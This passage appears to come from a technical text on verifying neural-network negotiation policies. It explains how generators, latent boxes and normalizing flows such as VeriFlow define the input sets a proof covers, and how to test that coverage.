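Even buyers who aren't looking for a fault may bargain differently once they know of the commitment. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this kind of feedback its name in machine learning: deploying a model can change the data that the model meets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that arises when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

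W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖,

where W measures how far apart the two distributions are. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data. Otherwise, a log collected under an old policy φ describes D(φ), while the new policy will meet D(θ).

A log may end at t = 0.9 because the seller's previous software cut its price sharply at t = 0.85 and buyers accepted. The new policy makes no such cut, so more talks will run into the last minutes, which the log doesn't contain. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem, in which a learner observes only the features that people choose to present in response to the current classifier, never their real ones. Past bids likewise show how buyers responded to the old policy, and may show little about what they were willing to pay.

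Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a distinction that economists drew in the 1950s between private predictions, which don't affect events, and public ones, which do. A price limit that nobody knows about resembles a private prediction, but a commitment has to be public to work. Announcing the limit works as a commitment only if it changes buyers' behaviour, and that change makes the old log out of date.

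The seller could collect a new log after each deployment, then retrain and verify again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a theorem that repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that best fits the data it produces, if ε is small enough and the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped). The loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex. Stability also concerns average loss, so a stable policy could still have a violation that no buyer has found yet.

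### Inputs outside the buyer's reach

The argument about steering applies only to inputs that the buyer can influence. She chooses her bids and how long to wait, but she can't change the client's costs, the stock in the warehouse or, usually, the number of rival buyers, so no arrow in the graph changes these coordinates. If the policy breaks its limit only when costs are unusually high, as they were in 1% of past cases, even a skilled buyer can't cause a violation. Past frequencies are then reasonable evidence of the risk, provided that costs follow the same pattern as before.

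This suggests treating the two kinds of input differently. For bids and times, the verified set should include everything the protocol allows, even if it has never occurred. For costs, the author could use the logged range with a margin. Suppose the policy must not offer less than the client's cost, which has never exceeded 0.4. The retrained policy, whose lowest legal offer is 0.42, meets this requirement for every legal sequence of bids and any cost up to 0.42. If the cost rose to 0.45, the proof would no longer cover the client, but the buyer could not have caused the rise.

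A buyer who can't raise the client's costs may still read about a shortage of materials and start negotiating that week. Unusual cases could then make up much more than 1% of the talks she starts, so the logged range is safe only for inputs that buyers can neither change nor observe before they decide when to negotiate.

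## Using a generative model to define the input set

A log of past negotiations can also be used to train a *generator*, a network that turns a few random numbers into realistic inputs. Whoever writes the query places the generator in front of the policy, and the verifier then searches over those few numbers instead of the policy's inputs. Researchers developed this method between 2019 and 2023, mostly for networks that read images, where nobody can write down which inputs are valid. The search region can again be a simple box, but which situations it represents depends on the quality of the generator.

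### Placing a generator before the policy

Write g for the generator and z for the list of numbers it takes. The possible values of z form the *latent space*. If Z is a box in that space, the query becomes:

for every z in Z, f(g(z)) ≥ r.

The verified set X is now everything that g produces from Z. Together, g and the policy form one larger network, so an ordinary verifier can handle the query if it supports the components of both. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries can also refer to the two networks separately. If the verifier finds a z that breaks the claim, running g on z gives the corresponding policy input.

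The sorting step that turned any two numbers into a legal pair of bids was a small generator, written by hand. A complete one for the seller's policy takes three numbers between 0 and 1:

p = min(z₁, z₂), b = max(z₁, z₂), t = z₃

The generative model produces exactly the inputs in which the bid doesn't fall. With it, the verifier finds the original policy's violation near the deadline and proves the claim for the retrained policy.

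A generator that learns from logs has the same gaps as the logs. Suppose every logged negotiation ended by t = 0.9, and the trained generator computes t = 0.9·z₃ and still generates the bids correctly. The verifier then proves the claim for the original policy, as it did with the range of the whole log, because no value of z produces an input from the last minutes. The seller could see from such a short formula that t never reaches 0.95, but with a large network she would need a test of fit, or a flow model (a generator that also runs backwards), to find out whether any code in Z produces a given input.

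A trained generator may also follow the protocol only roughly. Suppose it still stops at t = 0.9 but sets p = z₂ and b = max(z₁, z₂ − 0.2), which lets a bid fall by up to 0.2. The verifier then reports an offer of 0.38, for example when the bid drops from 0.5 to 0.3 at t = 0.9. This violation is spurious because the protocol forbids that drop. If the seller corrects the generator so that bids never fall, she gets her proof, but the real violation near the deadline goes undetected, as it did after the mistaken repair to the hand-written constraints.

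### From sampling to proof

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, joined generators to classifiers of handwritten digits to make a claim about digits in general rather than about small neighbourhoods of particular test images. Their first measure, *global correctness*, is the probability that the classifier gives the right label to an image generated from a random latent point z. A stricter measure, *global robustness*, also requires the right label for the images generated from every latent point within ε of z.

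Fijalkow and Gupta estimated global correctness by sampling, since 10,000 random images give the probability to within about one percentage point. Estimating global robustness was impractical because a decent estimate needed tens of thousands of local checks, and each took a verifier between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so they only searched for failures.

All eight of Fijalkow and Gupta's classifiers scored above 99% on the standard test images. On images from a generator also trained on rotated, slanted and shifted digits, they scored between 92.8% and 97.7%. On images from a generator trained only on the standard digits, they scored 97.8% or more. The scores therefore depended on the generator's training data. Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger collection and got much the same results from both. This suggests that chance in training has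 little effect, but any kinds of images missing from the collection are presumably missing from both halves.

Five people also looked at 100 generated digits. They correctly identified 96, and the other four were either "rubbish" or misidentified. A test on samples can allow for such failures by requiring the classifier to score 96% instead of 100%. A proof must hold for every z, so a single patch of latent space that produces rubbish can be enough for the verifier to return "violated".

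Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, used proof instead of sampling and gave the generator inputs that a person can understand. Their network uses a camera image to estimate a car's distance from a lane marker. The generator takes the true distance and the car's angle to the marker, and draws the corresponding 16 × 16 pixel image. It learned to do this from 10,000 driving-simulator images.

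Serrano and colleagues divided the ranges of distance and angle into 400 cells. For each cell, a solver tried to prove that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the true value. It succeeded for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126. This took 208 hours, although both networks were tiny.

A map of the results shows that the estimates failed close to the marker at negative angles and about three metres from it at positive ones. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can recreate it without interpreting a picture. A similar map for the seller's policy, plotted by bid and elapsed time, would show all the failures in a strip next to the deadline.

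In a second experiment, some lane markings had a gap, and the generator received a learned latent number that controlled the gap's width. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided. During training, a second network, the encoder, computes the latent number. Serrano and colleagues had to keep the encoder small because otherwise the latent number also carried information about distance and angle, and changing it would have moved the car as well as changing the gap.

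### How realistic the counterexamples became

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, turned the idea into a general procedure that works with existing tools. It needs the network f, the claim, a trained generator g with d latent numbers, a verifier and a limit c:

1. Place g before f to form the network f(g(z)).
2. Let each latent number vary from −c to c. If the claim already had a precondition, apply it to g(z).
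3. Run the verifier on the new query.
4. If it returns a counterexample z, run g on it and report g(z). Otherwise report "valid" or "unknown".

They used two kinds of generator, a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) and a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an input into latent numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. Training also pushes the latent numbers towards a standard normal distribution, so that the decoder can later turn random draws from that distribution into new inputs. In a GAN, the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated inputs from real ones.

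The study tested two networks, one that classifies small pictures of clothing and one that steers a drone. A typical claim about the clothing classifier was that whenever it labels a picture a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". The claims about the drone network were that it doesn't turn the drone sharply when it estimates a low risk of collision. Toledo and colleagues ran three verifiers and four tools that only search for violations. They trained 93 generators, 91 to produce pictures of clothing and two to produce the drone's camera images.

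To measure realism, they trained a separate, larger VAE and had it reconstruct each counterexample 100 times. The score is the average similarity between the counterexample and its reconstructions, with 1 meaning identical. The VAE reconstructs images well when they resemble the training data, but reconstructs noise poorly. For the clothing classifier, the median score was below 0.1 without a generator and above 0.6 with one. With the generator, the counterexamples mostly resembled boots, trousers or sandals instead of noise.

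However, counterexamples from the generator tended to score higher than the median real test picture, so the score can't measure realism alone. It is probably also higher for plain, typical pictures, which a small generator is good at producing.

Adding the generator reduced the number of violations found by the best search tool only moderately, from 85 to 71, but it had a more striking effect on the proofs. The verifiers could not prove any of the 20 clothing claims over all possible pictures, but with the generator one of them, nnenum, proved 25 problems (apparently counting each of five runs separately).

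Those proofs cover only the clothing images that the generator can produce, which must leave out most real clothes. The generator had just two latent numbers and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. It was kept that small so that every verifier could run it. A seller could get an easy proof in the same way, by training a generator too small to reproduce the difficult negotiations.

The drone's network was too large for the verifiers, so Toledo and colleagues used only a search tool. Without a generator, the tool found violations of all ten claims in each of five runs. It found violations of six claims with the VAE and only two with the GAN, although both had learned from the same images. In discussing the clothing results, Toledo and colleagues suggest that a violation that disappears when the generator is added was probably invalid. It may also disappear because the generator can't produce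 that image, and the difference between the VAE and the GAN shows that this explanation should be taken seriously.

Other choices also changed the results. With one of the clothing generators, the search found 25 violations out of a possible 100 when the latent numbers stayed within ±0.25, and 95 when they could reach ±1.25.

### The corners of the latent box

Toledo and colleagues would have preferred a ball to a box in latent space, because a normal distribution is equally dense in every direction. But the verifiers of the time could not handle the curved boundary, so the team used the smallest box around the ball. This makes little difference when there are few latent numbers, but with many it brings back the problem that boxes had in the original input space.

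If a generative model has 50 latent numbers, each with a standard normal distribution, a typical point lies about √50, or 7, from the centre, because the squares of the coordinates average 1. More than 99% of points lie between 5 and 9 from the centre. The corners of a box with limits of ±5 are 5·√50, or about 35, from the centre. A ball of radius 10 holds more than 99.99% of the distribution but has only about two parts in 10¹³ of the box's volume.

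Nearly all of the box therefore consists of latent points that the generator almost never received in training. Its outputs there are extrapolations and may not resemble any real bargaining situation, but the verifier still has to cover them. The excess inputs are now in the generator's input space instead of the policy's.

Shrinking the box doesn't help. Limits of ±1 would bring the corners in to a distance of 7, but the box would then leave out almost the entire distribution, because all 50 coordinates fall within those limits only about five times in a billion draws.

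The same arithmetic applies to the paper's claim that a limit of c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is correct for a single latent number. In 50 dimensions, the ball of radius 5 holds only about 0.1% of the distribution. The box holds 99.997%, only because it also includes the corners.

The generator for the seller avoids the problem because its three latent numbers can be uniform between 0 and 1, which makes every point of the box equally likely, including the corners. A designer who trains a generator from scratch could avoid it by choosing uniform latent numbers or by using only a few latent numbers.

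### Readable inputs and latent ones

A designer can keep the latent part small, as in a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a *conditional* generator placed before the controller takes four numbers as input. Two have plain meanings: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two are latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that account for changes in the surroundings.

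The author can set the limits on position and heading from knowledge of the taxiway, and can add a linear constraint to rule out impossible combinations of the two. A counterexample then includes a position and a heading that an engineer can check. The two latent numbers are harder to interpret, because nobody can tell from their limits of ±0.8 whether the set includes rain or low sun. If the training images contained neither, the set almost certainly doesn't.

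The same division could work for the seller's limit. Bids and times would be the readable inputs, with the protocol written as constraints on them, and latent variables would represent only what nobody can define, such as phrasing.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a conditional generator for changes that have no simple formula, such as fog in a photograph. The generator takes a real image and a set of latent numbers, and returns a version with more or less of the change. For each image, the verified set contains every version whose latent numbers stay within a distance of δ standard deviations from the generator's average for that image. Like the neighbourhoods around logged negotiations, this set starts from a recorded example, but it extends in a realistic direction.

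One obstacle was that image generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Verifiers that accepted sigmoids replaced each one with a straight-line approximation and could not refine it if it was too loose. Wu and colleagues' method tightens the approximation only around the false counterexamples it has produced. This removes false alarms caused by the verifier, but not those caused by a poor generator.

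The tests used 100 images for each kind of change, with up to 20 minutes per image. For digits slanted to one side, the method certified 76 images at δ = 0.1, four at 0.2 and none at 0.5. For changes in brightness the numbers were 99, 96 and 89, and for fog in colour photographs 84, 64 and 11. The classifier may still be right about an image without a certificate, since the method may have run out of time.

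Sampling from the generator can't replace a proof, because classifiers with similar accuracy on samples can have very different certification rates. In another comparison, two digit classifiers were correct on 78.7% and 79.5% of images with the learned slant, but at δ = 0.1 the method certified the first on 37.0% of the images tested and the second on 73.8%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They suggest that people inspect each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. They also want people to check the changes the generator has learned, which could be done whether or not the proof succeeds.

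Even a good generator usually misses real inputs by a little. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, if training goes well enough, some generated image will probably lie close to each real one. But a generator that turns two numbers into 784 pixels covers only a thin surface in the space of images, and real images hardly ever lie exactly on that surface, so almost every real image is, strictly, an omitted situation. An author could thicken the surface by adding a small error term to each generated coordinate, but the verifier would then have to cover every value of those terms too. This adds only three inputs for the seller's three numbers, but hundreds for an image.

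### Avoiding reconstructed inputs

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, identify three weaknesses in placing a generator before the network. The chosen latent region may not match the intended set of real inputs. The proof covers reconstructions, which may be blurry or lack a feature, so a network can appear to ignore spectacles because the generator never produces them. The verifier must also analyse the generator as well as the network, which is slow.

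Hanspal and Lomuscio's alternative splits the network into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer. They attach a small invertible network that converts features into latent numbers. To verify a region of latent space, they run this small network backwards to get a region of features, and the verifier then analyses only the later layers. A decoder is still needed for training and for drawing counterexamples, but the proof does not use it.

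They compared the methods on a network that classifies faces by gender. Each of 100 queries took two images that differed in the pose of the head, and asked whether the network gives the same answer along the whole line between their latent codes:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator first | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper generator first | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
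| Very deep generator first | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Invertible network, fewest layers verified | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Invertible network, most layers verified | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The very deep generator reconstructed the faces best but yielded no proofs. Anyone using the older method therefore has to choose between realistic inputs and inputs that a verifier can handle.

The 61 proofs and the new method's 99 aren't directly comparable, because the earlier method checks a set of reconstructed images and the new one checks a set of features, which may be easier to verify. The new method's counterexamples also aren't fully reliable. When Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded them into images and ran the whole network, only 34% of the violations on faces persisted, compared with 85% on traffic signs and 70% on clothing. A short search near each failed counterexample raised these shares to between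 92% and 100%.

The latent region may still not match the intended inputs, so the method does not solve the first weakness. Like the patterns of active neurons, it also uses part of the network under test to define the verified set. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers and the invertible network together amount to an ordinary encoder. However, when the property to verify is a price limit, an unusual negotiation that produces strange features could still fall outside the chosen region.

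### What the competitions still test

The annual verification competition has kept this line of work alive as a set of test problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list three benchmarks with generators in the main track, and all three returned in 2026:

| Benchmark | What the generator receives | Claim | Problems in 2026 |
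|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle, four latent numbers | A second network reads about the same distance from the image | 21 |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft position and heading, two latent numbers | The taxiing controller stays close to a linear formula | 60 |
| Distribution shift | A digit, latent numbers for its slant | The classifier still recognises the digit | 72 |

Together they make up less than 5% of the problems in the 2026 main track. The distribution-shift benchmark is of the same kind as Wu and colleagues' experiments. Some of the cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier searches over only five numbers.

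The cGAN benchmark is unusual because it tests the generator itself. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the second network should estimate roughly that distance from the image. A proof of this is some evidence that the readable input means what its label suggests, but it isn't conclusive because the two networks were trained together and could share a mistake.

None of the three involves text. The competition's benchmark for text, safeNLP, still uses boxes around sentence vectors.

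### A generator of negotiation messages

All the generators described so far produce images, except those in the seller's small examples. The requirements for a generator of negotiation messages are therefore inferred from that work, and no experiment here tests them.

The generative model would need readable inputs for the facts of the negotiation, such as the current offer, earlier offers, the time and any conditions. The author could then impose the protocol on these inputs, and a counterexample would describe a negotiation that someone could recreate. The model would also need latent numbers that vary the wording without changing those facts. Serrano and colleagues had to restrict their encoder to keep a gap in a line from affecting the distance. Wording seems harder to separate from meaning, as the two sentences about going below 50 showed.

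A check like the one in the cGAN benchmark could help. A second network would read the price and conditions back from each message, and the verifier would have to prove that they match what the generator received. As with boxes around sentences, this matters mostly when the limit comes from the client's written instructions.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the generative model must have a form that verifiers can analyse. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it. Toledo and colleagues excluded image generators that work in a similar way because they needed an explicit latent space. Token choice is also discontinuous, so a tiny change in z can replace one word with another and alter everything after it. The verifier would have to track these discontinuities through the whole message.

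A generator could avoid the jumps by producing sentence vectors directly. That would suit the verifier, but the embedding gap would return. The input set would be a curved region instead of a box around sentence vectors. The region would probably be a closer fit, but a point in it still might not represent a message.

Templates are a more modest option. With 200 hand-written sentence patterns, 100 prices and 20 delivery dates, there are 400,000 possible messages. A program can run the policy on every one, so checking single messages doesn't require a verifier. But there are about 10⁵⁶ possible histories of ten such messages, which is too many to run. The templates would also leave out most of what people write.

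A generator trained on ordinary messages would also seldom produce planted instructions like those that changed the models' behaviour in Liu's benchmark, even though a buyer can write one at any time. It would seldom produce unusual bids and times either, though a buyer can choose those too. A hand-written generator can cover every bid and time that the protocol allows.

Learned generators seem better suited to facts the buyer can't influence. Suppose the policy also receives the client's costs for materials, energy and transport, which tend to rise and fall together. A box over the three would include many combinations that have never occurred, such as expensive energy with very cheap transport. A small generator with one or two latent variables could follow the pattern in past records, while the sorting step supplied the bids. The proof would cover every legal sequence of bids, but only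 the costs the generator can produce, so a sudden rise in energy prices alone could put the client's costs outside the proof's coverage.

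## Choosing and checking how much of the distribution is covered

A seller who verifies her policy with the special kind of generator used in *VeriFlow* can tell buyers that the proof covers, say, 95% of the negotiations she has had, provided the generator has learned the distribution of past cases well. An ordinary generator gives her no basis for such a figure. The percentage only measures how many cases are covered, and a rare case that is left out can still be legitimate and involve a lot of money.

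### Why a latent box has no percentage

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) built an image generator for a taxiing aircraft. The generator has two latent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. It often produced images with artifacts near the edges of this square of possible values, so they narrowed the limits to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the square.

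The 64% figure is how often random latent numbers fall in the smaller square, not the share of real runway images that the proof covers. A common view of the runway might come from a tiny part of the square, a rare view might come from a large part, and some real views might not come from any part of it. A GAN can't run backwards, so finding the latent numbers for a given image takes a search. A VAE has an encoder to find them, but Abu Zaid and colleagues point out that its training doesn't ensure that common examples land near the centre and rare ones near the edge. Shrinking the box might therefore remove common cases first.

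Another approach gives up the coverage percentage and uses latent numbers with known meanings. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained an image generator whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as the lighting, which a simulator recorded with each image. A box of latent values therefore represents a known range of conditions. The generator reproduced held-out images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. In an emergency-braking task with colour images, the verification reached a conclusion for over 80% of the possible starting states.

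A named range is usually more useful to a buyer than a share of the distribution, because the buyer can see which situations the proof covers. But using a range requires someone to be able to name and record each quantity. A share is most useful for facts that vary together in ways nobody can easily write down, such as a client's costs.

### How VeriFlow ties a region to a share

A flow is an invertible function F that turns latent numbers z into an input x = F(z). The latent numbers follow a simple *base distribution* with density p_B. The density of the generated inputs is then

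p_D(x) = |det J(x)| · p_B(F⁻¹(x)),

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F⁻¹. Its determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or shrinks volume near x. The *density level set* for a cut-off t contains every x with p_D(x) > t. Lowering t enlarges the set, so the author can choose a cut-off at which it holds a share q of the distribution.

In many flows the determinant varies from place to place. An input can then have a high density because its latent point is near the centre, or because F squeezes a lot of latent space into a small region around that input, so the level set may have a complicated shape in latent space. VeriFlow keeps the determinant at a constant value c, so p_D(x) > t exactly when p_B(F⁻¹(x)) > t/c. Every level set of the inputs therefore corresponds to a level set of the base distribution that contains the same share of the probability.

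The main building block that makes this possible is the *additive coupling layer*. It splits the coordinates into two groups, u and v, and computes

u′ = u, v′ = v + m(u),

where m is a neural network. To invert the layer, subtract m(u′) from v′. The layer slides parts of the space past each other without changing their volume, like pushing a deck of cards sideways. If m uses ReLUs, the layer is also piecewise linear, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. VeriFlow combines these layers with invertible linear maps, which have constant determinants too.

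The base distribution has to give the level sets flat sides. In VeriFlow, its density depends only on a norm of z, meaning a measure of its distance from the centre. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest one. If the density falls as the norm grows, the level set with share q is

{z : ‖z‖ ≤ r(q)},

where r(q) is the value that the norm stays below with probability q. For the ℓ∞ norm this is a box, and for the ℓ1 norm it is a diamond or its equivalent in more dimensions. Linear constraints describe both exactly. A normal distribution would give a ball, whose curved boundary forced Toledo and colleagues to use a box with unwanted corners.

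### An example with two costs

Suppose the client's cost is the sum of an energy cost e and a transport cost s, and transport becomes more expensive when energy costs more than usual. A flow for the two might be

e = 0.15 + 0.01·z₁

s = 0.15 + 0.01·(z₂ + max(0, z₁))

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Laplace variables, so the base density is ¼·exp(−|z₁| − |z₂|). F shrinks every area by a factor of 10,000, so the density of the costs is 2,500·exp(−|z₁| − |z₂|).

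The norm |z₁| + |z₂| stays below r with probability 1 − (1 + r)·exp(−r). For a share of 95%, r is 4.74, and four inequalities describe the level set:

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4.74, z₁ − z₂ ≤ 4.74, −z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4.74, −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 4.74

With d latent numbers, this list would have 2ᵈ inequalities, but adding a variable for each absolute value reduces it to 2d + 1. To check whether the set contains expensive energy with cheap transport, say e = 0.19 and s = 0.11, the seller runs the flow backwards. This gives z = (4, −8), which has a norm of 12, so the combination lies well outside the set.

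The retrained policy never offers less than 0.42 to a buyer who follows the protocol. Over the 95% set, r is 4.74 and the highest total cost is 0.30 + 0.02·4.74, or about 0.395, so the verifier proves that every offer covers the cost. Over the 99% set, r is 6.64 and the highest total cost is 0.433, so the verifier returns a violation. Every offer covers the cost up to r = 6, where the set contains 98.3% of the distribution.

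That figure understates how often the policy covers the cost. Under the same distribution, costs exceed 0.42 only about 0.17% of the time, because most points outside the diamond have ordinary or low costs. The probability of a safe output is therefore about 99.8%. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes guaranteed limits on this probability by finding safe and unsafe regions. A seller who wants to know how often she might lose money would prefer this probability to the level set, which gives her a region in which she never loses money.

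### What the constant determinant costs

*On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that flows with a constant determinant can't approximate every distribution. The learned density has as many peaks as the base distribution, usually one. If the data form two clusters, the flow leaves a thin bridge of fairly high density between them and gives the clusters the wrong densities.

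A seller's log could easily have this shape, with many small consumer sales, some large contracts and nothing in between. The bridge would fill the gap with deals that nobody has negotiated, combining features of both. Draxler and colleagues suggest learning how the latent points' distance from the centre varies, which VeriFlow does, and using a base distribution with several peaks. The seller could also train one flow for each kind of sale and verify each separately, as Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow for each handwritten digit. Separate flows would also help with categories such as fast and slow delivery, since a flow produces a continuous range of values.

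With many latent numbers, the corners of the region cause trouble again. In an earlier version of their paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return extreme points, which often produce unrealistic images even in a region meant to hold the most typical 1%. This is partly due to the region's geometry. With 100 Laplace-distributed latent numbers, each has an average size of 1, but the 1% region has a radius of about 78, so it includes a point where one latent number is 78 and all the others are zero. The training data is unlikely to have included anything similar. A base distribution with a different spread of norms improved the images, but Abu Zaid and colleagues still describe calibrating the level sets as a challenge. An ℓ∞ base distribution would give a simple box, but first experiments suggested problems with the quality of the fit.

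### What the experiments established

Abu Zaid and colleagues check whether a flow has learned a distribution by running real images backwards through it and comparing the resulting latent points with the base distribution. They test the norms of these points separately from their directions.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For norms, it is the largest difference between the share of test images a level set should hold and the share it does hold. For the digit 0 it was 0.0375, so a region labelled 95% would hold between about 91% and 99% of those images. A gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.152). Results for the other digits were similar, though some didn't meet the acceptance criterion.

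The tests of direction failed. In a symmetric base distribution, each latent number should be positive as often as negative, but only about half of the 784 passed that test. A test of whether the points spread evenly in all directions failed with a p-value of practically zero. Abu Zaid and colleagues infer that the regions hold about the right share of real images but probably also include unreal ones, in directions where no data lie. They also say the regions contain the true level sets very well. The norm test supports a weaker conclusion than that, because a region can hold 95% of real cases without holding the most typical 95%.

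In the verification experiment, Marabou took 3.7 seconds to prove that a small digit classifier keeps its answer when any image in the learned region changes slightly. Checking images one at a time took longer than this once there were more than about 170 images with Marabou, or 160 with α,β-CROWN. The standard test set has around 1,000 images of each digit, so a single query over the region could save time as well as cover far more inputs.

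However, Marabou behaved erratically when the query combined several networks, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the level set with a small box near its centre. The box contained less than 1% of the intended region. The timing shows that a verifier can handle a flow and a classifier together, but not that it can prove a claim over a region holding 95% of the data. They acknowledge that the times may be optimistic. Their description of the experiment also gives the covered share as 1 − q, although by their definition it is q, so a seller who copied that wording could advertise a region covering 5% of the data as covering 95%.

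### Recalibrating on held-out cases

If the flow's percentages are somewhat wrong, the seller can correct them without retraining. She takes, say, 1,000 cost records that she didn't use for training, runs each backwards through the flow and sorts the norms of the resulting vectors. The 950th smallest norm is the radius that holds 95% of these records. If it is 5.3 instead of 4.74, she uses 5.3. The highest cost in the larger region is 0.406, so the proof still succeeds.

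She could also start from the proof and work out the coverage from it. The verifier has shown that the claim holds up to a radius of 6, and by the flow's formula that region contains 98.3% of the distribution. If only 970 of 1,000 fresh records fall inside it, she should report 97%.

Recalibration works no matter how poor the flow is, as long as the held-out records are a fair sample of future cases. With 1,000 held-out records, a region recalibrated to 95% will almost certainly contain between 93% and 97% of new cases from the same source. Verifying the policy over this region also gives a stronger result than testing it on the 950 records inside, because the proof covers every point in the region.

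But counting the real records inside the region doesn't tell us what else the region contains. If the flow had missed the link between energy and transport, the seller could still enlarge its region until it held 95% of the records, and the region might then include many combinations that never occur. The count also doesn't tell us whether the remaining 5% are scattered oddities or include every contract signed during a fuel shortage.

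The percentage also describes only the period and the buyers that produced the records. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) bounds a model's average loss after conditions change by its old average loss plus ρ·L, where ρ limits how far the distribution of inputs moves and L limits how sharply the loss can respond. Someone has to choose ρ or estimate it from data, and old records can't show how far next year's costs will move. Even with a good ρ, the bound applies only to the average loss, which is weaker than a guarantee that no offer falls below the cost.

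### Precision and recall

A learned region can omit real situations or include unreal ones. *Recall* is the share of real inputs that the region contains, and *precision* is the share of generated inputs that are real. Low recall weakens a proof because the omitted situations go unchecked, and low precision weakens a reported violation because its input may not be real. Both measures are averages, so even at 99%, the policy might misbehave only on the missing or unreal 1%.

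Katz and colleagues measured recall by using a verification tool to find the generated image closest to each training image, then reporting the share of training images within a chosen distance. The measure revealed that one generator produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line. It couldn't have revealed a kind of view that the training images also lacked. The choice of distance also matters more in a negotiation than in a blurry picture. The original policy keeps its limit at t = 0.95 and breaks it at t = 0.96, so it may keep the limit in a generated case and break it in a real case close by. A flow avoids this problem, because running it backwards shows whether the region contains the exact case.

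Standard scores for generators are a poor substitute for such checks. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of precision-type and recall-type measures on artificial distributions with known right answers. Every measure failed many of the tests, and they conclude that none can show whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another. None reliably detected a large error in one coordinate when many others were correct, so a generator that got ten bids right and the elapsed time badly wrong might score well. The measures also failed to distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, mostly when the steps were very fine.

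*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) offers new measures in response and reports that they do well on the same tests. *CADMA* (2026) argues that most recall-type measures reduce coverage to geometry and can give high scores to generators that cover the data poorly. A seller would benefit more from knowing where the errors are. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) estimates a ratio at each point that is near 0 where the generator produces unrealistic cases and near 2 where it misses real ones. If the values near 2 cluster in the last minutes of the talks, the seller knows which negotiations to add.

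### Testing a region for a negotiator

Nobody seems to have tested a learned bargaining domain in these ways, so the following plan adapts the work on images.

The seller should set aside whole negotiations for testing, preferably the most recent ones, because turns from the same negotiation are too similar to count as separate tests. A negotiation counts as covered only if every turn lies inside the region. If each of 20 turns had an independent 99% chance of being inside, the region would cover only 82% of negotiations. The seller should also report coverage for each kind of sale, since the region could cover 95% of negotiations overall but no large contracts. If 300 fresh negotiations all lie inside the region, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such negotiations.

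Held-out negotiations are unlikely to include situations that the log lacks, so experienced negotiators should write some test cases, ideally before they see the region or the policy. A negotiator might propose a sudden rise in energy prices that leaves transport costs unchanged, with e = 0.25 and s = 0.15. The flow maps this to z = (10, −10), far outside the region, so the proof doesn't cover it even though the policy's lowest offer would still exceed the total cost of 0.40. The share of expert cases inside the region doesn't estimate any probability, because nobody drew them at random, but even one legitimate case outside the region reveals a gap.

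To measure precision, people have to judge generated cases. Software can first reject any that break a written rule. The judges would then see the remaining cases mixed with real ones, without labels, and decide whether each could be a genuine negotiation. Asking whether a case looks normal would only measure how common it seems. Some generated cases should come from the corners of the region, where solvers tend to find counterexamples. If the judges reject real cases almost as often as generated ones, we learn little about the generator from their verdicts.

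### Whether a rare situation may be left out

A density level set excludes the cases with the lowest density, whatever makes them rare. A typing error in the log and a contract that comes up once in ten years can have the same density. Probably only the typing error should be left out of the verified set, but density alone can't distinguish the two.

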